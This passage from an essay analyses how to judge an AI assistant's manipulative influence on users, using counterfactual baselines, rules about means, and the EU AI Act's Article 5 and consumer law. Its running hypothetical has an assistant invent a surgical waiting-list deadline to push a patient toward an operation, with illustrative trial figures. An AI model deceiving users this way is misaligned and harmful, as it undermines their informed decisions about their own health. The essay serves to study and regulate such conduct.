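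The definition also depends on which options the model includes. In another example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid hitting a stationary car. This injures its passenger, Bob, but less than the collision would have. If the car could only steer or do nothing, it harmed him but not strictly, and the manufacturer has a defence. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have swerved safely. If he is right and the model includes that option, the harm is strict. A developer whose assistant can only refuse or give the pushy answer could use the same defence as the manufacturer, so an investigator should ask why an accurate explanation wasn't among the options.

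The paper also gives the example of a scanning system that finds brain tumours more accurately than doctors do on average. The system misses a tumour that a doctor would have found, and the patient dies. His family would compare his death with the outcome if a doctor had examined him. The hospital could reply that using the system was the best policy and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. In the paper's terms, the family and the hospital disagree about the default.

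### Judging the means instead

Perhaps we could ask how an AI influenced someone instead of how far it moved them. If an assistant lies to Maya, that is wrong whatever she would have done otherwise. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* draws a similar distinction between theories of coercion. Most work since Nozick's essay explains coercion by how a demand changes the victim's situation, and so typically needs a baseline. The alternative is to focus on what the coercer does, such as how an armed robber uses his gun.

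Rules about means let a developer forbid invented deadlines without estimating what anyone would otherwise have decided, and let a monitor look for such deadlines in the logs. They also cover lies that nobody believes, which have no influence relative to any baseline.

Working out what the lie did requires the comparison again. Suppose the assistant tells 100 people like Maya about an invented deadline on the surgeon's waiting list, and 65 have the operation. If the same answer had left out the deadline, 52 would have had it. The assistant broke a rule against lying 100 times, but compensation for unwanted operations depends on the 13 additional operations. For any one of the 65 patients, the chance that the deadline made the difference is at least 13 in 65, or 20%.

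Judging the means an AI uses to influence people also requires choosing a baseline. "Selective emphasis" means more emphasis than a fair selection would give, so someone has to say what a fair selection is. Whether an omission misleads depends on what the listener needed to know. Invented facts are the easiest case because they can be compared with the truth, but even a literally true statement can mislead because of what people will infer from it.

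Some influence that people worry about involves no bad means. An assistant that sincerely repeats an outdated trial result has not deceived anyone in the usual sense, but it can still move Maya by 15 points. If we judged influence only by its means, we would have to ignore this case or call it negligence, and calling it negligence brings back the question of what the developer owed her.

### "Would not have otherwise taken"

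The manipulation ban in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act depends on both the means of influence and a comparison. It applies only if people's behaviour is distorted "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" and they therefore take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken". Below, four possible meanings of "otherwise" are applied to the fake-deadline answer, after which 65% choose surgery.

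| What "otherwise" could mean | Share choosing surgery | Changed decisions per 100 people, at least |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer without the fake deadline | 52% | 13 |
| An answer with everything she needs to decide | 50% | 15 |
| No assistant | 40% | 25 |
| A typical assistant | 60% | 5 |

The typical assistant is the baseline that fits the wording worst. If every rival also invented deadlines, the number of changed decisions could fall to zero even though everyone's ability to decide was impaired. Using no assistant as the baseline also fits poorly, because it would count decisions that changed because of accurate advice in the same reply. Since the decision has to follow from the impairment, the natural comparison is with a person whose ability to decide is intact. That suggests using the same answer without the technique as the baseline or, if the rest of the answer leaves out something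 important, a properly informed decision.

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the prohibitions use EU consumer law to interpret distorted behaviour. They exclude lawful persuasion from the ban, which they define as influence that is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information and leaves people able to choose freely. The guidelines therefore favour the informed decision as the baseline.

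Consumer law is more explicit. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 uses nearly the same words as Article 5, but for decisions to buy. It also covers misleading omissions, in which a trader leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and the omission causes or is likely to cause her to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. The comparison is therefore with a consumer who received the information. This is a moralised baseline, with the duty written into the law. A clinic that sold Maya an operation through an assistant that did not mention a known risk would probably breach that duty.

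The directive's test is based not on Maya but on an average consumer who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". According to the preamble, the test is not statistical, and courts judge for themselves how such a person would typically react. If a judge thinks a circumspect patient would have phoned the surgeon to check the deadline, there is no distortion, even if 13 people in 100 fell for it in a trial.

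But when a practice is aimed at a group that is especially vulnerable because of illness, age or credulity, the test uses an average member of that group. And in a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions.

Article 5 refers to "a person or a group of persons" and does not mention an average consumer. A regulator could therefore argue that a trial on people like Maya is better evidence than a judge's assumption about how a careful shopper would behave. The trial would be easy to run, because the company would only have to delete the forbidden sentence for a random half of its users.

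But the baseline should remove all the forbidden techniques together. If a fake deadline and an invented testimonial were each enough to bring the share to 65%, removing them one at a time would show no effect from either, as with the two assistants that gave the same advice.
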